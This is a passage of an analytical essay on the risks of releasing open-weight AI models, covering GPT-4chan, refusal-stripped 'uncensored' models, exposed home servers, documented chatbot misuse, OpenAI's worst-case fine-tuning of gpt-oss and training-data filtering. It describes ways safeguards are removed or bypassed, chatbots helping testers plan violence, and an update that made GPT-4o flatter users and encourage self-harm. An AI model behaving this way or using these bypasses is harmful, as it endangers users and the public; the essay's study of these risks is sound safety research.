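The dispute over LLaMA produced most of the arguments that people still use. Supporters of release made their case in the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, published in October 2023. They granted that people can abuse open models but said that people can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They argued that openness would let independent researchers find faults, help regulators hold companies to account, and make it easier for newcomers to compete. Solaiman adds that without open release, a few large companies, mostly in Western countries, would decide what people all over the world can use the technology for, even though views on what a model should refuse differ with culture and religion.

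Opponents answer that a published model can't be recalled, corrected or monitored. After the LLaMA leak, Meta could not count the copies. Blumenthal and Hawley accepted most of the case for openness, including the benefits for research and competition, but concluded that central control works better against abuse "at least at this stage".

Some of the research that supporters of publication want can be done without releasing weights. The makers of Grover argued that publishing a text generator helps defenders because the generator is the best detector of its own output. OpenAI tested this on GPT-2 and found that RoBERTa, a different kind of model, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equal size. RoBERTa had to learn from examples of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI had published months before the weights. But an attacker can fine-tune a model so that its text looks different. When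 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%. To prepare for such attacks, researchers need the weights or a maker willing to do the fine-tuning for them.

Access on the maker's terms also gives the maker some control over what its critics publish. OpenAI's contract let it veto its partners' publications only for safety reasons, but OpenAI would have judged whether those reasons applied. This seems to me the best reply to the suggestion that researchers can simply apply for access.

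Critics say that release is irreversible, and supporters of release reply that withholding a model doesn't last either. Clark, who had warned in 2023 that LLaMA was part of a "race to the bottom", wrote a year later: "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. That is true of any particular model, but delay can still be useful. If costs fell 2.5-fold every year, a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost $10 million two and a half years later. Few criminals could pay that, and defenders would have had time to prepare.

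Supporters can also point out that people misuse hosted models. The senators themselves mentioned that criminals had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud. The case against a release then depends on how much harm it adds to what people could already do, and in 2023 nobody had measured this for LLaMA.

Neither side's reply changes the fact that a maker can host a model first and publish it later, but cannot undo publication. When the danger is uncertain, that is a good reason to start with hosting, provided that the maker uses the time to look for harm and says in advance what would persuade it to publish.

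### What licence terms can do

A licence lets users copy and use a model on certain conditions. If they break the conditions, the owner can withdraw permission, demand that websites remove copies, or sue. This works well against organisations that can be identified and located and have something to lose. Stanford banned commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence required it and because OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. The researchers also asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights.

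To enforce the same licence against a fraudster, Meta would have to notice that a message came from LLaMA, find out who sent it, and bring a case in a country whose courts would act. Each step is difficult when the person downloaded the weights anonymously and runs them at home. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter someone already risking prison for fraud. OpenAI's contract for GPT-2 was much stronger and gave partners unlimited liability, but it worked because OpenAI knew who the partners were.

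LLaMA's licence therefore kept a law-abiding start-up from building a product on the model, while a spammer with the leaked weights could ignore it. Terms against misuse still have some value, since they give a hosting site grounds to remove a harmful version and show honest developers what the maker considers unacceptable. But they can also put off users the maker wants. PodRocket lists gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 among the American models that gained many users with the help of permissive licences. Google restricted how earlier Gemma models could be used, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without those restrictions.

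## GPT-4chan and later modified chatbots: what misuse has been observed

The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 could cite little actual misuse of LLaMA. A better-documented case had happened a year earlier, when Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that he used more than 130 million posts. Kilcher named his model GPT-4chan and, according to Fortune (2022), warned that it was "quite vile".

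### Thirty thousand undisclosed posts

Kilcher let bots running GPT-4chan post on the board without telling its users. The Next Web reports that they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than a tenth of the board's total. Kilcher stopped the bots after a second run, by which time they had written over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Some users had already guessed that a bot was at work, because what appeared to be one person in the Seychelles was posting everywhere.

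On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the model's weights on Hugging Face. People downloaded them more than 1,400 times before the site cut off access, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. Kilcher did not publish the code for the bots.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed teenagers to hateful text without their knowledge. She wanted researchers to apply for access to the model, as they do for medical data. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement calling Kilcher's deployment of the model "a clear example of irresponsible practice". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* also quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who opposed unrestricted deployment but thought a letter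 condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

Kilcher called the experiment a prank and said that people on that board expect bots and foul language. He repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm that GPT-4chan had made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words would not have. He was asking about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. A few days after publication, *The Gradient* called the reply "borderline absurd" and argued that a ready-made model plainly saves work for anyone who wants to build a hate-speech bot.

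Kilcher asked the right question about publishing the weights, but it was much too early for the lack of an answer to count in his favour. The question also does not excuse the 30,000 posts. His bots wrote them before he published anything, so the release of GPT-4chan did not cause them. The release of GPT-J helped him produce them, because EleutherAI had no way to notice what he was doing and cut him off.

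He also claimed that the model had some scientific value because it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. *The Gradient* points out that on the multiple-choice version of the test, all the models compared did worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning had probably made GPT-4chan lose some common misconceptions and answer more randomly.

### What Hugging Face could stop

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the upload. The company had no content policy that covered the case, and its feature for restricting downloads was not ready. KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, records how the company changed its mind. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first left the model up, partly because of the truthfulness result. He required a warning on the page about the model's problems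 and did not allow visitors to try it in their browsers. After further complaints, staff rushed out the restriction feature and applied it to the model. They later blocked access altogether.

When one user wrote that he could no longer load the model, another replied on the same page with a link to a copy on the Internet Archive.

A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, limit who downloads it, turn off the tools for running it on the site, and suspend the uploader. None of these steps affects copies people already have. In this case 4chan had the more useful control because the posts had to appear there, and Kilcher says 4chan blocked him.

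Gorwa and Veale explain that models are harder to moderate than posts. A moderator can read a post and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model's effects depend on how people later use it. GPT-4chan could generate harassment, or examples for training a program that detects harassment. It was also an unusually easy case to moderate because its maker said where its training text came from, while moderators have much less information about a general-purpose model.

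Hugging Face now has a content policy. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms, the policy bans all sexual material involving minors and requires uploaders to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the company acts only on such reports. They found that 16.5% of the models they classed as uncensored carried a label restricting their audience.

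Image generators show the same limits more clearly. 404 Media reports that when the site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face does not use all the control it has. It can filter image tools that run on its own computers, as any operator of a hosted model can. Yet in a review of nearly 500 such tools, cited in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked what users put in.

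### How many modified models there are

Kilcher publicly described what he had done with his model. Few people who use modified models do this, so the evidence comes mostly from tests of what the models will say and from counts of models or downloads, which show what people can get. Evidence of actual harm has to come from court files, victims' reports or operators' records. Press coverage often fails to distinguish between these kinds of evidence.

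Removing a model's refusals has become easy, and the number of modified models has risen quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, from January 2024 to early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. After an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. The totals are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its work against human judgement.

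Other counts use other definitions. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR published by WYSU, reports over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 "uncensored" models, but their count includes models that never had refusals to remove.

That broad definition makes their download figures hard to use. An average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Ten models account for almost half of that, and most of the ten are ordinary releases. The most downloaded, with 20 million, is the original Mistral 7B, which people use for all sorts of purposes. The developer of the automated tool gives a narrower figure. According to Digital Today, he says that people have made over 3,500 models with it and downloaded them more than 13 million times. He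 has an interest in reporting a large number, and one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

The supply of modified models depends on relatively few people. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) covers 8,608 of these models and finds that the top 20 providers account for nearly 86% of downloads. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed versions. A hosting site could therefore substantially reduce the supply by acting against a few accounts, at least until others took over. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs notes that copies of its models still circulate.

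10a Labs also looked for programs built on these models and found 1,643 on GitHub. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The others could be used for either lawful or harmful purposes. Together, the 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or seven each on average, so most probably have few users. A program advertised as a hacking tool is evidence of what its author wanted to offer, but not that anyone used it to break into a computer.

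### Open models on exposed computers

Some people who run a model at home leave it open to strangers, often perhaps without meaning to. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting makes it reachable from the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, searched for such computers over 293 days. For each one it found, it recorded which models were on offer, what they could do and, where the computer revealed it, the system prompt.

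The scan found 175,108 computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of the computers offered models that could use tools, for instance to run code or contact other software.

At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard prompt meant to remove the model's safeguards. The true share must be higher, because the researchers could count only prompts that were visible from outside. But such a prompt does not alter the weights, so some of these models may still have refused harmful requests.

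All 175,108 computers lacked the filters, account checks and monitoring of a hosted service. Anyone who found one could have used it to write spam at the owner's expense. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the computers, so in many cases nobody could have contacted the owner to complain.

The study did not record what people asked the models, so it does not show how many crimes they committed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the security company behind SentinelLABS, described the use of this capacity as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal" in a news report carried by LexisNexis. SentinelLABS had mostly described what attackers could do, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, asserts that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams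 and worse, and classes this as harm that has already occurred.

### What the models will say

Tests leave little doubt that modified models comply with far more harmful requests than unmodified ones. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues found rates of 69% and 23%. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so nonsense would count too. But they also had two language models score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the modified models averaged above 4, while the unmodified ones averaged below 2.

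Compliance matters less if a search engine would have found the same information. In a pilot published in July 2026, the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 models and compared the answers with what web searches produced. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what a search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway.

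Two of the 27 were open models that somebody had stripped of their refusals. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. They do not account for most of the assistance, though. If every model received the same number of questions, these two gave 2/27 of the answers. Suppose all of their answers gave real assistance. The share among the other 25 models would still be:

(1/3 − 2/27) / (25/27) = 7/25 = 28%

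So models with their safeguards in place gave most of the help. Many were also easy to mislead, and compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose.

The organisation concluded that "Open versus closed was not the dividing line". The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The two stripped models and two from Mistral ranked lowest. Only four of the 27 models were closed, which is too few for a reliable comparison between the groups. The finding also applies to models as their makers released them. An outsider could remove Falcon3's refusals, but could not do this to Claude without its weights.

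The pilot was also limited to English, allowed no follow-up questions, and covered 26 of the 151 uses on Tech Against Terrorism's list. The organisation regards the results as a minimum because a real attacker could rephrase a question or keep asking. That seems right for how often the models would comply, but the pilot only graded their text. It did not test whether a person with bad intentions could have used that text to carry anything out.

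Other tests also found weak safeguards in unmodified models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, although the American government's testers had found the model relatively hard to jailbreak. Both results can be true, because a model can reliably refuse what it was trained to refuse without having been trained to refuse these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

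Hosted chatbots as a group did not reliably refuse harmful requests. SOFX describes an investigation in which eight of ten chatbots helped testers who posed as teenagers planning violence. Another non-profit found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Crime, fraud and abuse on record

Most of the documented crime involves hosted chatbots. In 2025, criminals used Claude Code with Anthropic's hosted model to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. They stole data and threatened to expose it. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a program to detect similar activity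 and passed technical details to the authorities. It also found North Korean operatives using Claude in a scheme that placed fraudulent IT workers with large companies.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds, or some 560, had used Claude to write malware or other tools for attacks. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and the figure does not show how many attacks succeeded. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further cases, including surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that only one of these cases involved the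 company's most capable models.

ChatGPT, which is also hosted, has a similar record of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers who used it to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer was foreign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and used ChatGPT to write posts, code for managing the accounts, and its staff's work reports.

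Refusals sometimes work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, though it edited reports on other covert operations for the same user. A user refused by one chatbot may just turn to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

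One case from 2025 combined a hosted chatbot with a model whose weights are public. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine a phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek. They could have meant DeepSeek's own service or a private copy of the model, and the options for stopping them would differ greatly between the two. The report does not mention any victims.

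The record for open models consists mostly of services on offer and of claims by users:

- WormGPT, a chatbot that its makers marketed to criminals, reportedly ran on GPT-J, the model that Kilcher had used.
- Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used uncensored open models. Most offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. About 71% of the services also offered censored or closed models.
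- On three underground forums, the same researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced users who taught newcomers how to build their own alternatives to WormGPT.
- NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The model was probably an open one, but nobody has confirmed the claim.

Some of the clearest harm involves the erotic services. Lin and colleagues report that people have used uncensored open models for role-play that sexualises children. In most of the hacking and extremism cases, the evidence shows only what somebody offered or said.

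Violence is the most serious misuse on record and one of the hardest to interpret. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation does not specify in its announcement how many of the tools were open, and the attacks might have succeeded without AI. SOFX mentions one case in which, according to Finnish court records, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT, a hosted chatbot, to research a stabbing attack.

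### Why private use leaves few traces

Operators found nearly all the cases involving hosted models by searching their own logs. The maker of a downloaded model has no such logs, and the model can run without an internet connection. The victim of a scam sees only the finished message, which looks much the same whichever model wrote it.

Private misuse therefore comes to light mainly when someone boasts about it, sells it as a service, leaves a computer open, or loses the computer to the police. This distorts any comparison. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 frauds with hosted chatbots and 5,000 with private models, and that outsiders learn of 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the private ones. The public record would then contain 200 hosted cases and 50 private ones. Someone who read it would conclude that hosted chatbots were four times as popular with fraudsters, when in fact private models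 were five times as popular. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates of detection.)

The record may still be roughly right, because the best hosted models are more capable than anything a criminal can run at home, and easier to use. The phishing group had access to DeepSeek but still asked ChatGPT for help. Clark's experience with GPT-2 also suggests that misuse spreads more when a tool becomes convenient than when it first becomes available.

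Counting downloads as crimes would not fill the gap either, because people also have legitimate reasons to use these models. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA run models at home for privacy, for reliability and to experiment, and that some want to avoid what they see as censorship. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models that don't refuse requests are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. The developer of the automated tool compares AI to a search engine and objects that a very small group of companies decides what everyone else may ask.

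Police could supply some of the missing evidence. When they seize a suspect's computer, they could record whether it holds a downloaded model, whether anyone had altered the model, and what the suspect asked it. They could then publish the totals. Researchers would learn more about misuse of open models from a few hundred such records than from another count of downloads.

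## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

The maker of an open-weight model learns little about its misuse after release, so it has to estimate the danger beforehand. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, a pair of language models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. In April, outsiders had found that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not roll back gpt-oss in this way.

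Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the version the developer releases. An attacker can train the model to stop refusing, and may be able to train it to do harmful tasks better. Developers should therefore, they argue, assess the worst version that a hostile user could make from the published weights. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, built such versions, tested them and kept them private.

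### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The researchers tested the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold for it and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

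OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in each area, using OpenAI's own training methods.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a level defined in the company's safety rules. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

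For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had bypassed them. OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the comparison with o3 was with a level of risk OpenAI had accepted before, not with its most capable system.

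### How the altered models scored

Four of the biology tests had scores from human experts for comparison. The table combines the results in the paper and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; about level with the other open models |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts; about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
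| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3; slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a high-scoring expert | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the other open models |

Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do once it has been altered. On the first test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one scored higher than the experts.

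Wallace and colleagues conclude that the altered model stayed below o3, although it scored one point higher than o3 on the test of practical knowledge. In OpenAI's model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss instead of a slightly earlier one, o3 is ahead on that test, by 1.2 points according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Since the two versions are nearly identical, the result is best treated as a tie. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web access. "Below o3" fairly describes the results as a whole, but the margin in biology was small.

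In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored 3 points below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

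An attacker may also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula for the share of puzzles solved in k attempts:

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail for the same reasons. For illustration, if p is 5% and every attempt is independent, α is 1 and 100 attempts at each puzzle solve 99% of them. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones and solve 40%. The researchers fitted a curve to the actual results and estimated from it that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

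OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that neither altered version had reached High. Outside experts from SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft, as did the researcher Daniel Kang. They could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the experts had marked as urgent. It did not adopt a proposal to give the model better supporting software in every test, because it expected little gain.

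### Marginal risk, step by step

Yannic Kilcher had asked his critics what harm GPT-4chan made possible that older tools did not. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of question into a procedure with six steps. They applied it to seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found six of them incomplete. In the case of gpt-oss and biology, the steps work out like this:

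1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Wallace and colleagues describe a skilled, well-funded attacker, while OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. The two are connected, because the skilled attacker could alter the model and post it for novices to download.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. The study compares gpt-oss with other models and with experts, but not with a novice who has only a search engine. In an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, people with access to language models did no better at planning a biological attack than people with only the internet. That exercise used older models.
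3. Describe the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that stronger defences may come at a later stage. OpenAI's study doesn't assess those defences.
4. Measure what the open model adds. This is the main subject of the study. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.
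5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Wallace and colleagues recommend investment in protection against biological threats, but they do not estimate how well it would work.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers do this frankly. Their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and some scores could be off by several points through chance. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

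The study therefore gives good evidence that gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open models in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks the release might cause, which also depends on the second, third and fifth steps.

The researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training or web access as the altered gpt-oss. With both, those models would probably have scored higher than the table suggests, so the altered gpt-oss may have added even less than it seemed to.

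The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for programs that search for software flaws, because defenders can use the same programs. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce and which had already harmed people. The framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

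### When every release adds a little

The baseline for judging gpt-oss rose while OpenAI was still testing it. The company had mainly been comparing the model with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which supported its conclusion that the release would not add much. A few weeks earlier, the same release would have seemed to add more. Zhang notes that people can agree on the size of a marginal risk only if they share a baseline, which is often hard to establish.

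Small increases can also add up. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best open model scores 40. If each new release adds 3 points, the seventh will score 61, yet each maker could truthfully say that its model added only 3 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that makers should also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI applied an absolute limit by asking whether gpt-oss could reach the High threshold. Such a limit deals with the problem as long as every maker has one and keeps to it. If one maker publishes a model above the limit, the others can say that publishing their own equally dangerous models adds no further danger. That argument would have some merit, because the first model would still be available if they withheld theirs.

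But two models with the same score can differ a lot in how many people can use them. R1 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but the larger gpt-oss fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes, and the smaller one runs on 16, which many home computers have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured added risk only by test scores, and that a model might also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune, so gpt-oss may have added more risk than its scores indicate. Bengio and colleagues also mention in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attackers can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar hosted ones. A comparison between open models would not detect this effect.

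### Attacks that nobody tried

OpenAI's result also depends on how good its simulated attack was. A real attacker might have better data or supporting software, or think of a method that OpenAI did not. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, might help a state of moderate means develop weapons of mass destruction.

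This problem gets worse over time for open-weight models, because the weights that OpenAI tested in 2025 will stay the same while methods for getting more out of a model will improve.

The researchers can reply that they tried several approaches in cybersecurity besides their main one, and none raised the scores by more than four points. Few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or its computing budget. Outsiders have the same weights and can repeat the test, and a failed attack by a strong team is still better evidence than a refusal rate. This argument seems right for attacks in the near future, but it is weaker for what someone might do with the same weights in five years.

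Some people think makers should not have to prove this much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk framework, wrote in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that they had found very little evidence of open language models helping bad actors more than closed ones. They would rather regulate misuse, for instance by acting against websites that spread fake sexual images. But they wrote this in 2024, when the leading open models were Llama 2 and Mixtral, so their finding is not evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

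### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

One such method is to build a safeguard into the weights that an attacker can't easily remove. Most attempts try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and they have not worked well. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack such models, even the best safeguards fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

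O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning the material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw everything. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon:

- A program compared every document with a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
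- In the strong version of the filter, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. This took out 8.42% of the main training text, including much that was harmless.
- In the weaker version, for the last stage of training, a small language model read the suspicious documents and put the harmless ones back.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

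The result was hard to measure with the standard test, which uses four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss compared with the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense or ordinary biology.

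They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning, which often breaks other safeguards by accident, did not restore the knowledge either.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one, because they could use the text in place of the knowledge they lacked. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped against this. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

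O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than beginners at finding answers on the web, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no test of this in large models.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics, on the theory that this would make a model safer than just leaving the information out. It did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

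Filtering had no visible effect on gpt-oss's ability in biology. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology from the training text and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. With refusals removed from both, they did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, which may explain why the result differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how the maker does it.

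### What researchers found in 2026

Removing whole documents wastes good text, because a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, and they were not noticeably worse at other subjects.

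The effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained on token-filtered data, and about 1/30 to match one trained on document-filtered data. The filtered models also withstood ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models treated with one of the best methods for removing knowledge after training.

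In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated how much it costs to undo the filtering of training data. They studied models that learn from the chemical sequences of proteins instead of from ordinary text. These are not chatbots, but makers often filter them in the same way and publish the weights. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with larger models losing more, but left them about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took at most about $80 of computing time.

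Maiwald and colleagues made the same calculation for *Deep Ignorance*. They estimate that one full attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. The filter that resisted fine-tuning better than any rival would therefore not delay OpenAI's imagined attacker, who has at least a million dollars. It might stop someone who lacks the skill to fine-tune a model or can't put together the right text. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle getting that data is.

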